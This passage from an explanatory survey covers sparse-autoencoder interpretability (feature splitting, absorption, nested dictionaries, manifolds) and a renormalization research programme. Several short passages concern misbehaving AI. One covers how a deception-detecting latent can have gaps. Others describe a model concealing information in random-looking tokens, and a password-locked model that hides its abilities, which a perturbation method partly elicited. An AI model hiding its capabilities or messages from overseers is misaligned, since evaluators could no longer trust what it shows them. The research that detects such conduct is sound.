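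This problem is harder than the geometry of a large model would suggest. With 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, interference is about half as strong as a typical property, compared with 0.11 times as strong for 50 active directions in 4,096 dimensions. But frequency matters in any number of dimensions, because missing a rare direction adds little to the average squared error. In the artificial data, the most common directions were active in 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 per million. Missing one of the rarest adds roughly 1/20,000 as much error as missing one of the most common, so training puts little pressure on the autoencoder to give it a latent.

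## How dictionary size changes the features found, from 2023

A larger dictionary has room for rarer properties, but enlarging it also changes the latents for common ones. In 2023, Anthropic trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of a one-layer transformer. The smallest dictionary had a single latent for base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One responded mostly to letters within base64 and another mostly to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encoded ordinary text, which the researchers discovered by decoding the strings that activated it.

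Researchers call this feature splitting. The narrower latents also had different effects on the transformer's predictions, so they were not arbitrary fragments. A general latent for "the" in mathematical writing raised the probability of words like "theorem" and "denominator". A narrower latent from a larger dictionary, for "the" in machine learning papers, raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". Latents could also merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the splits did not form a simple tree.

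Small dictionaries may capture a network's true features only coarsely, and a large enough dictionary might give each one its own latent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trace this conjecture to Anthropic's study, although that study did not settle whether networks consist of features at all. Leask and colleagues say a set of true features should be unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature splits into simpler parts). The differences between random seeds already count against uniqueness, so they tested completeness and atomicity.

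### Moving latents between dictionaries

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller dictionary is complete by adding latents from a larger one, one at a time, and measuring the change in reconstruction error. The paper calls this stitching. Suppose a representation is u + v, where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the smaller dictionary reconstructs only v. The squared error is 1. Adding a latent for u reduces the error to 0, so that latent carries new information. Adding a second latent for v instead makes the reconstruction 2v, and the error rises to 2. A latent that raises the error in this way repeats something the smaller dictionary already has.

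The main experiments used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. A latent's highest cosine similarity to any direction in the smaller dictionary predicted fairly well whether it reduced or increased the error. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce it, and more similar ones tended to increase it. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from its usual 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

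So the smaller dictionary lacked some properties altogether, rather than just describing them too coarsely. The remaining latents in the larger dictionary mostly described information the smaller one already captured, but with fewer latents active. When Leask and colleagues swapped groups of the smaller dictionary's latents for their closest counterparts in the larger one, the average number of active latents fell.

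Some of these counterparts resembled several old latents at once, which feature splitting doesn't explain. Suppose each image shows one of three shapes in one of three colours. Six latents, one for each shape and each colour, can describe every image, with two active for a blue square. If there are instead nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations once the dictionary has room for them, even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

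### Splitting "Einstein" into parts

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 latents, on the directions of the first. It represented each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary as a sum of about four of its own. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system split into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

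The parts closely resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. Replacing each part with its nearest ordinary latent, and retraining only the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. In another test, a language model read descriptions of the parts and tried to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong candidates were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

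This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries aren't atomic. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was trained on, and much of the rest may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The result is therefore better evidence that the Einstein latent is partly a combination than that it is entirely one. The meta-SAE also has its own size and sparsity level, so there is no better reason to think its latents are atomic. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether a unique, complete and atomic set exists, and they studied only two fairly small models.

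### Why general latents develop gaps

When every input with a specific property also has a more general one, the sparsity penalty can damage the latent for the general property. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short", where p and c are perpendicular and have length 1. The representation of "short" contains p + c, while the representations of other words that start with S contain p and something else. Suppose there are 1,000 words that start with S, and 50 of them are "short".

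| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | active on all 1,000 words | active on 950, silent on "short" |
| Specific latent | active on 50, direction c | active on 50, direction (p + c)/√2 |
| Total activations | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| Total L1 penalty, divided by λ | 1,050 | about 1,021 |
| Error in p and c | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct p and c perfectly, but the one with the gap has a lower penalty. An ordinary encoder can produce the gap by using p − c as the encoder direction for the general latent, because the inner product of p − c is 1 with p and 0 with p + c. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents the general version of this argument, in which the reconstruction stays the same and only the penalty falls.

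Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and produced it with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, the latent for the general feature was inactive whenever the latent for the specific one was active.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B by prompting the model to name the first letter of a word. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are classifiers fitted to labelled activations. One latent in a dictionary of about 16,000 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. It did not respond to "short", although the probe and the model both identified that word's first letter correctly.

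Another latent responded to "short" instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe as the general latent's, but the latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. Removing it had no significant effect once the researchers had subtracted the probe's direction from it. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from information that the dictionary had assigned to the latent for that word.

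Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It became more common as dictionaries grew larger or used fewer active latents, with average rates of up to about 0.35 according to the survey. The rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. They consider it an underestimate because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

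*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the rate uses a probe's direction as the standard, rather than the model's own units. If the model itself stored "short" as an exception, a latent that didn't activate on "short" would describe the model correctly. The removal experiment makes this unlikely, since the effect depended on the same direction the probe uses for other S words, but this is a single example from one dictionary.

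Gaps in a latent's coverage matter most when people use it as a detector. For example, a latent meant to detect deception could fail to activate on one kind of deception. Someone who inspects the texts that activate it most strongly will see only correct examples and may conclude that it detects every kind.

"Absorption" has a second meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for the case where latents for apple, banana and pear collapse into one direction for fruit. Suppose k specific properties are active at once, each active latent costs λ, and α is the size of what distinguishes each property from the shared direction. Separate latents cost kλ. One shared latent costs λ plus a squared error of kα², so it is cheaper when

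λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. For large k, the threshold approaches α², so the dictionary merges differences much smaller than √λ into the shared latent. The penalty λ therefore determines how small a difference the dictionary can represent separately. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 settings tested.

### Too few active latents

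Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some numbers of active latents are wrong for a given network and text, and that having too few can corrupt nearly every latent in the dictionary. Most studies treat the number as a matter of preference, since fewer active latents are easier to interpret and more of them reconstruct the network's activations better.

Suppose that when property B is present, property A is also present 80% of the time, and that each has strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. If the autoencoder can use only one latent, a latent along B alone leaves out A whenever it occurs, giving an average squared error of 0.8. A latent along B + 0.8A reduces the average error to 0.16 but represents B less cleanly. If A and B tend not to occur together, B's latent includes a negative amount of A instead. A latent for French poetry might therefore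 include a meaningless negative component along the direction for Harry Potter.

In their main artificial test, with 50 properties and an average of 11 present at a time, an autoencoder with 11 active latents recovered all the true directions. With only five active latents, training produced mixtures of those directions, with a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions under the same limit. The common practice of comparing autoencoders by reconstruction at a fixed sparsity would therefore lead researchers to reject the correct dictionary.

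Too many active latents also produced mixtures, but many latents stayed correct. Starting with too many and reducing the number during training led to the right directions, whereas starting with too few left lasting errors.

The right number of active latents is unknown for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions, because directions that mix some of the same components are more similar. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct number. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and probes built from a few latents also performed best near 200. Many public dictionaries use fewer than 100 active latents.

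The measure is better at ruling out numbers of active latents that are too low than at finding the best number. For one Gemma layer, it barely changed over a wide range. In another layer, some latents seemed to have become cleaner at 750 active latents and others more mixed, so one number may not suit them all. The best number also depends on the test. In the experiments on first letters, individual latents were the best detectors when 25 to 100 latents were active, but Chanin and colleagues warn against treating this as a general optimum because the results varied by letter.

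### Nested dictionaries

The most successful repair for absorption so far is to train dictionaries of several sizes inside one another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, number the latents and choose a series of sizes, such as 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the input on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

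Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

plus a term to keep latents from becoming inactive.

In the earlier example, the general latent for S would belong to the smallest dictionary and the latent for "short" to a larger one. If the general latent does not activate on "short", the smallest dictionary misses both p and c, for an error of 2. If it does activate, the error is 1. Unless the sparsity pressure is very strong, leaving the general latent inactive on "short" no longer lowers the training loss.

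In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one latent that responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a general latent for female words that still responded to both names.

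On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared their method with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per input across a batch instead of the exact number for each input. Both dictionaries averaged 40 active latents per input.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
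| Relative training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

The Matryoshka dictionaries also did better on two tests of isolating a concept. In one, researchers remove the latents for a misleading clue, such as gender in a classifier that should identify professions. In the other, they remove the latents for one class and check that classifiers for other classes still work. On most measures, their performance improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while the alternatives often got worse. When Bussmann and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, the model's loss rose by about the same amount for both methods at higher numbers of active latents, so the lost 2% of variance seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

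The improvement is large and the drawback small, but the researcher still has to choose the nested sizes, and these determine which properties count as general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting does not guarantee the same latents in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

### Choosing latents one after another

An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once, so it can't take account of what the other latents have already explained. Matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing, selects them in sequence:

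1. Start with the whole representation as the remainder.
2. Find the direction that has the largest inner product with the remainder.
3. Subtract that direction's contribution.
4. Repeat with what is left, for a chosen number of steps.

If a dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the representation (3, 0) has inner products of 3 and 2.4 with them. An encoder that used these directions to compute both latents at once would make both active. Matching pursuit picks the first direction and subtracts (3, 0), which leaves a residual of zero, so the second latent stays inactive.

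Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built this procedure into a sparse autoencoder. They tested it on 20 artificial concepts: 11 general ones, and nine specific ones that fell under three of the general ones. Ordinary autoencoders showed absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders preserved the hierarchy but made related specific concepts point away from one another. Matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the relations within each level, unless the concepts within a level were very similar. On four image models, it also explained more variance than the alternatives with the same number of active latents. Users can add steps without retraining, and doing so never increases the error.

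A larger test, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), is less favourable to matching pursuit. Its data consisted of 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with realistic differences in frequency, correlations and a hierarchy. The dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that dictionaries for real models are also too small. Matching pursuit reconstructed the data best but recovered the known directions poorly. Squeezing the same features into fewer dimensions improved its reconstruction but worsened its recovery, apparently because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. Better reconstruction on image models is therefore weak evidence that matching pursuit finds better features there.

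Matryoshka dictionaries recovered the directions best, despite reconstructing poorly. Their latents still reached an average F1 of only about 0.88 as detectors, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained with the correct labels. Every feature in this benchmark is a straight direction, so curved or otherwise unusual features can't explain the gap, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to the autoencoders and their training. Part of the gap comes from having four times as many features as latents, which makes latents more likely to mix features, but a user of a real dictionary would face the same problem.

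Researchers can also use artificial data with known features to check benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this with 35 trained autoencoders, three deliberately damaged ones and one that is perfect by construction. A sound benchmark should rank the perfect one first and the damaged ones last.

### The assumption of independence

Work from 2026 offers a more general diagnosis. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats a representation h as Dz plus random noise, where D contains the dictionary's directions and z the latent activations. If the noise is Gaussian with variance s², the most probable z minimizes

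‖h − Dz‖² − 2s² log P(z),

where P(z) is the probability of those activations before one sees h. The L1 penalty λ Σ zⱼ corresponds to P(z) proportional to the product of e^(−λzⱼ/2s²) over all latents. A product of separate factors means that the latents are independent, so the penalty implies that properties occur independently of one another.

If 10% of words start with S and 0.1% are the word "short", the properties "short" and "starts with S" would occur together in 0.01% of words if they were independent. They actually occur together in 0.1% of words, ten times as often, because "short" always starts with S. A latent that merges the two properties makes the activations look more independent than the properties are.

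Two other proposals try to correct the mismatch directly. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to penalties applied to each input separately, and adds a term for consistency between inputs. It reports less of both without worse reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns a hierarchy as part of the dictionary. Both approaches make sense for general and specific properties, but language also contains correlations that don't form a hierarchy, such as the one between "doctor" and "hospital".

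### Circles, curves and surfaces

All these methods give each latent a single direction, but some properties need more than one. The days of the week are the standard example. Leask and colleagues recount that Joshua Engels and others found a cluster of GPT-2 latents whose combined reconstructions of weekday names form a circle. On an ideal circle of radius 1, neighbouring days would be about 51 degrees (360/7) apart. Sunday and Tuesday would both have the value 0.62 along the direction for Monday, so a second direction is needed to tell them apart. The circle is a single two-dimensional feature, and splitting it into seven day latents would hide the order of the days.

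The activation rule also affects which shapes a latent can isolate, which Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues studied in 2025. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Whether a TopK latent without offsets is active depends on how it compares with other latents, and doubling the length of a representation doesn't change the result. TopK can therefore separate concepts by angle but not by length, so it would miss "onion-like" features, whose layers differ in length.

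A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a circle with almost any number of latents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that using more latents, each active on a shorter arc, could slightly reduce the loss.

If each point on a circle of radius 1 is an exact sum of its two nearest directions, and n latents are evenly spaced around the circle, the activations add up to tan(π/n)/(π/n) on average. This is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for sixteen. If λ is 0.1 and the circle is present in 5% of representations, going from eight latents to sixteen reduces the average loss by about 0.0002, or 0.000026 per added latent. A latent for an unrelated property of strength 1 that occurs once in 100,000 representations would reduce it by only about 0.000009,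 so training would favour a finer covering of the circle over the missing property. Michaud and colleagues raise this possibility, but whether it happens on a large scale in language models depends on how common such curves are and how strongly they vary.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found evidence of tiling in trained models. It examined features such as years, which lie along a curve. Each latent responded to a limited stretch of years, and neighbouring latents overlapped. Reconstructing the curves well took far more latents than the number of dimensions the curves occupy. The paper concludes that researchers should interpret groups of latents together in such cases.

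Tiling also makes the number of latents a poor count of the features in a network. Ten latents for overlapping ranges of years all represent parts of one continuous feature, the year, though they might look like ten separate facts about history. A larger dictionary would divide the same feature among twenty latents.

### Choosing a size for a task

The reconstruction error doesn't show a natural dictionary size either. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, each doubling in size reduced the mean squared error by 6% to 18%, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. The average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44.

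The effect of dictionary size on performance depended on the task. When Leask and colleagues used the single best latent to classify texts, the relation between dictionary size and accuracy differed across eight datasets. On a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in size. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task.

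This advice is sensible when the task has a measurable result. A filter that must catch every word for a woman needs a general latent without gaps, while a study of how a model treats the name Lily needs a specific one. The advice is less helpful for discovering what a network represents, because there is no score to choose by. Comparing sizes can still prevent mistakes. In Anthropic's smallest dictionaries, some latents responded to every occurrence of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, and seemed pointless. Larger dictionaries had many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the next token. Anthropic suggests starting with a coarse dictionary to find the broad categories of behaviour, then using finer ones to study the details.

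## Renormalization as a test of what can be ignored, from 2025

PCA, kernel rankings and sparse autoencoders shorten the description of a network, but they give no limit on how much the discarded detail could change the network's output. Since 2025, a group of physicists and AI safety researchers has looked to renormalization for such a limit. The group formed around Principles of Intelligence, an AI safety organization formerly called PIBBSS, and includes Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira.

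An early post, *Renormalization Redux* (2025), started from very wide networks, whose units behave like particles that don't interact, and suggested adding interactions as corrections. It described width, depth and the resolution of the data as competing scales whose relation to one another was unclear. A roadmap followed in March 2025. In February 2026, Greenspan and colleagues set out the full research programme under the name "scale-aware interpretability". Their paper describes what a guarantee would look like and collects related work, but it has no new experiments and proves no bound for any network.

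### The network's cutoff and the analyst's

The programme separates two kinds of coarse-graining. One, implicit renormalization, is the coarse-graining a network itself performs on information during training or while processing an input. In a diffusion model, for example, added noise erases an image's texture before its overall composition, so the noise level orders the image's details from fine to coarse. The designers impose that order, but the network learns how to represent the image at each level. Language models have no such imposed order, but they track both properties that change slowly, such as topic, and properties that change quickly, such as grammar.

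An analyst performs explicit renormalization on the trained network, for instance by truncating a spectrum, clustering units or fitting a sparse autoencoder.

Each kind has its own cutoff. Limited data, network size and training time restrict how fine a distinction the network can learn, while the analyst chooses how fine a description to produce. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the two should match. Fixed-kernel regression shows why. The network's cutoff can be calculated there, and was about 31 modes in the earlier example with 1,000 training inputs. If an analyst lists 100 modes, training hardly determined about 69 of them. Listing only 10 leaves out about 21 that the model uses, which is acceptable only if the observable doesn't depend on them.

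Nobody can do this calculation for a language model. Greenspan and colleagues cite gaps in kernel spectra and low-variance directions in activations as signs of a cutoff, but both are weak evidence, because a gap can come from the format of the data, as it did in Lin's modular addition network, and a low-variance direction can carry an entire output.

The 2026 paper also narrows the meaning of "scale". It treats width, learning rate and dictionary size as control parameters, which influence what kind of structure a network or tool develops, rather than as directions for coarse-graining. It still uses a growing dictionary as a rough example of increasing resolution. If a network has a single natural scale, Greenspan and colleagues expect it to combine several measurable scales, such as eigenvalue, noise level and span of text.

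### What a scheme takes in and returns

Greenspan and colleagues list three inputs and three outputs for any scheme of this kind. The table's last column applies the list to a language model of width 4,096.

| | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | features computed from the network | 4,096 directions in the final residual stream |
| Input | a scale and a cutoff | rank the directions by variance and keep 200 |
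| Input | an observable and a tolerance | the difference in score between two possible next tokens, to within 0.1 |
| Output | a smaller set of features | the 200 directions |
| Output | an order of relevance | the 200 directions, ranked by their effect on the score difference |
| Output | a bound on the discarded part | the largest change that the other 3,896 directions can cause |

PCA supplies the smaller set, and a researcher can measure the order of relevance by changing one direction at a time. The bound is the hard part. Let c stand for the 200 coordinates kept, f for the 3,896 discarded, and X(c, f) for the observable. Separation of scales then means that

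|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε

for every c the network can produce and all f and f′ within a stated range. The condition has to cover every c because the two parts can interact. If X = cf and f lies between 0 and 0.01, then f changes the observable by at most 0.01 when c is 1, but by up to 1 when c is 100.

Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic version is more realistic than this strict one. In the probabilistic version, the discarded components have little influence given the coarse description and the way fine and coarse components vary together. They would still prefer the strict version, because some of the behaviour they worry about is rare or hidden, and a guarantee about typical inputs would not rule it out. For example, a model might conceal information in tokens that look random.

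### Random tests and worst cases

The example in the table is simple enough to solve. Apart from normalization, the score difference is a linear function w·h of the final representation h. Let w_d be the part of w that lies in the 3,896 discarded directions. A perturbation of length r within those directions changes the score difference by

r‖w_d‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the perturbation and w_d. In the worst case cos θ is 1. For a random direction, it averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√3,896, or 1/62.4. A random perturbation therefore typically moves the observable about 62 times less than the worst perturbation of the same size.

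Suppose r and ‖w_d‖ are both 1. Random perturbations typically change the score difference by 0.016. Fewer than one in two billion changes it by more than the tolerance of 0.1, so a researcher could try a million without a failure. But a perturbation along w_d changes the score difference by 1, ten times the tolerance, and training or a person who wants to hide something can select that direction.

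Sampling is unnecessary for a linear observable, because r‖w_d‖ is the exact worst case. A perturbation in an earlier layer still has to pass through the rest of the network, which isn't linear. One can bound its effect by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance, but the product grows quickly. If each of 32 layers could stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the bound would be over 400,000 times the original perturbation, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

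A gradient-based search usually finds much more damaging perturbations than random sampling does. It can prove that a discarded component matters, but not that the component can be ignored, because the search may have missed a worse perturbation. Greenspan and colleagues propose checking empirically that perturbations in the tail of a spectrum barely move the observables. This is a sensible first test, but it can support a worst-case claim only if a proof covers the untested perturbations.

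Physicists often get their bounds from locality. If particles affect only their near neighbours, the influence of a small disturbance usually fades with distance. Coarse-graining can destroy this property. In the Ising chain, removing every second spin left a chain with a new coupling between neighbours. On a square grid, a removed spin has four neighbours a, b, c and d, and summing over its two values gives

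2 cosh(K(a + b + c + d)).

This takes three values, depending on whether the neighbours' sum has size 4, 2 or 0. Couplings between adjacent survivors can't reproduce all three, so the exact result also needs couplings between more distant spins and a term that involves all four neighbours at once. Further steps add more such terms. Dropping them keeps the description simple but no longer preserves the observables exactly.

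### Components that only look negligible

If removing small components damages the observable, Greenspan and colleagues see several possible explanations. The scale may order the components wrongly, for example by variance when the network organizes them by span of text. The cutoff may be at the wrong resolution. The measure of relevance may not match the detail that the computation depends on. For example, the last digit of a number contributes least to its size, but it alone determines whether the number is even.

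The fourth explanation is what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant parameter. It shrinks under coarse-graining, as an irrelevant parameter should, but large-scale behaviour still depends on its not being zero. The standard example is a magnet whose energy depends on its magnetization m as

tm² + um⁴.

When t is −1, the energy is lowest at m = 1/√(2u), which gives a magnetization of 2.2 for u = 0.1 and 22 for u = 0.001. At u = 0 there is no lowest energy, and the magnetization grows without limit. Dropping u therefore gives a nonsensical answer, even though u shrinks with every coarse-graining step in more than four dimensions.

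When t is positive, the lowest energy is at m = 0 whatever the value of u. Someone who tested the magnet only in that state would conclude that u has no effect on the magnetization. A network could similarly contain a component that does nothing on ordinary text but suppresses another component on unusual text. Greenspan and colleagues advise choosing observables that would reveal such cases, though that requires some idea of what to look for.

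### A toy model and a general tool

The programme follows the example of superposition research, where a toy model led to sparse autoencoders within about a year. Greenspan and colleagues call for a toy model of renormalization, a simple setting that shows how features combine and coarsen, ideally with a proven bound. They also call for a general renormalization tool that would describe a real network at adjustable resolution. Both were proposals in February 2026.

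Principles of Intelligence has since set up a research division called PIRAMID, with separate teams for theory, tools and synthetic data. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *Introducing PIRAMID* (2026).

The data team has come closest to the proposed toy model. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, generate inputs with a known hierarchy from percolation, the physics of randomly formed clusters:

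1. Take a grid in many dimensions and mark each site as occupied with probability p. Neighbouring occupied sites form clusters, and the occupied sites are the possible inputs.
2. Set p to its critical value, just at the point where an infinite cluster can form. The number of clusters with s sites then falls as s^(−5/2), so clusters ten times larger are about 316 times rarer.
3. Join neighbouring sites within each cluster one pair at a time, in random order. Each join creates a hidden variable that all the inputs in the merged group share.
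4. Compute the target for each input from the hidden variables on the path from the top of its cluster's tree down to that input.

Building a cluster of eight inputs takes seven joins, so its tree has 15 variables, one for each join and one for each input. A grid with many dimensions is too large to simulate directly, so Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson use an equivalence between these clusters and randomly merging trees to generate the inputs and the hierarchy together in almost linear time.

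The hierarchy here sorts whole inputs into classes and subclasses. It is closer to the relation between "scientist" and "Einstein" in a dictionary of latents than to the hierarchy in the random hierarchy model, where symbols combine into larger parts of a single input.

*PIRAMID progress and plans* (2026) describes a first experiment on these data. The team trained a network to predict the targets and then fitted linear probes for the hidden variables. The probes worked better on the network's activations than on the raw inputs, and the advantage was smaller for variables that cover larger groups. This fits the idea that broad groups are already visible in the inputs, while the network has to compute the finer ones. But the probes show only that the information is present, and the team plans to test whether the network uses it.

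The data would also allow a direct test of separation of scales. Suppose the variables at depth k in the tree contribute at most 2^(−k) to the target. Ignoring everything below depth 5 then changes the target by at most 2^(−5), or about 0.03. One could remove the matching components from a trained network and check whether its output also changes by no more than this. The results the team had reported by late July 2026 do not include such a test, or any other bound on the effect of discarding components.

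A more theoretical candidate is a toy model of renormalization based on singular learning theory, which studies models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability* (2026), a report on an April 2026 workshop, mentions a talk by Ben Gerraty on this toy model.

*PIRAMID progress and plans* reports the tools team's results on three approaches. One follows up Lin's work on modular addition, where the top eigenvectors of the empirical neural tangent kernel matched known wave patterns. The team has now found that removing the weight directions that correspond to the waves in a + b lowers accuracy much more than removing the same number of random directions. This is the first evidence that the network relies on these directions. The comparison is lenient, though, because random directions in a large space are expected to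 have little effect.

Another approach, Causal Perturbative Elicitation, searches for small changes to the weights that strongly affect what a network computes. With fewer than 64 prompts, it recovered 85% of the performance of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that hid its abilities unless given a password. Unlike the kernel, which relies on derivatives, it tests changes of finite size. It could show that a component assumed to be negligible actually matters, but failing to find an influential change would not prove that a component is negligible.

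The third approach builds sparse features into a language model from the start. At a billion parameters, the model has about 130,000 features per layer. Training takes roughly 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary model for the same amount of text, and the model also needs 5 to 10 times as much text. The team reports that its features have more causal influence than those of sparse autoencoders fitted after training. All three approaches are advances in finding influential features, but none is the general tool that the programme describes.

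### Grouping histories by what they predict

A different line of work avoids the need for a distance between components. It comes from computational mechanics, which studies how much of the past one must remember to predict the future. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2).

Replacing a history with its causal state loses no information that could help predict the future, so the bound ε is zero for any observable that depends only on those predictions.

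Suppose a source repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit, and an observer doesn't know where in the cycle it started. After seeing 01, the observer knows that a random bit comes next. After seeing 10, the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both histories therefore give a 50% chance that the next bit is 0. But the bit after next is certain to be 0 after 01, and has only a 25% chance of being 0 after 10. A description can therefore merge the two histories only if it doesn't have to predict more than one bit ahead.

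The observer's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the source's possible hidden positions. With three positions, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one position. In 2024, Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen and colleagues, including Teixeira, tested whether transformers represent these points. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from sources with a few hidden positions, and calculated an ideal observer's belief state after each sequence. They then fitted a linear map from the residual stream to those belief states.

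For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern in the triangle. The mapped activations came to reproduce this pattern during training. In a second source, different beliefs could give the same probabilities for the next symbol, as in the example of 01 and 10. The final layer alone did not show the full pattern for this source, but the activations of all the layers together did.

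The transformers had kept distinctions that mattered only for later symbols, although they were trained only to predict the next one. This is good evidence that a network's representation can reflect the structure of prediction in detail. However, the researchers knew the exact sources and which shape to look for. The hidden states behind natural text are unknown, and almost every document may have its own causal state. If so, grouping only texts with the same causal state would give no compression. Grouping texts with similar states requires choosing a tolerance, which is a cutoff.

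Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed a related criterion in 2024, which applies to whole levels of description. A coarse level is informationally closed if it predicts its own future as well as the finer level does. If X is the fine description and Z the coarse one, this means

I(future of Z; past of X | past of Z) = 0.

Suppose a system has fine states A₁, A₂ and B, and its coarse level merges A₁ and A₂ into A. If A₁ and A₂ both move to B with probability 0.1, knowing which one the system is in doesn't help predict the next coarse state. If A₁ moves to B with probability 0.1 and A₂ with probability 0.5, and the two are equally likely given the coarse history, knowing the fine state adds about 0.15 bits of information per step about the next coarse state, so the coarse level isn't closed.

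Greenspan and colleagues report that such closed levels are common in standard models from statistical physics, and that certain symmetries guarantee them. Magnetization and the number of particles are examples. They studied physical and computational models, not trained language models. The criterion must also require the observable to be useful, because a level whose value never changes is perfectly predictable from itself but gives no information about the system.

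### Objections to the analogy

Physicists can usually order the parts of a system by distance or energy. Neural networks have no agreed equivalent, and attention makes ordering harder because a token can draw directly on any earlier one. *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, an announcement from the same circle of researchers, warns that universality, causality and locality "may not cleanly map onto AI systems". The programme's researchers reply that long-range interactions still allow renormalization, but of a different kind, and that closeness could be measured between tokens, between inputs or through a kernel. But each measure can give a different ranking of what matters, and the researchers have no general way to choose among them.

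The lack of evident fixed points is a deeper problem. A fixed point is a set of couplings that further coarse-graining leaves unchanged. Many different materials can approach the same fixed point, which is why physicists can describe their large-scale behaviour with the same few parameters. Greenspan and colleagues concede that there is no fundamental reason for networks to behave this way. They would stop coarse-graining at the scale of the observable, since continuing indefinitely would probably leave only noise, and they accept that the resulting description may still have many dimensions. Peraza Coppola and colleagues offer some support for a weaker kind of universality. Their networks approach the same predictions as the dataset grows, but only for small departures from a fixed kernel.

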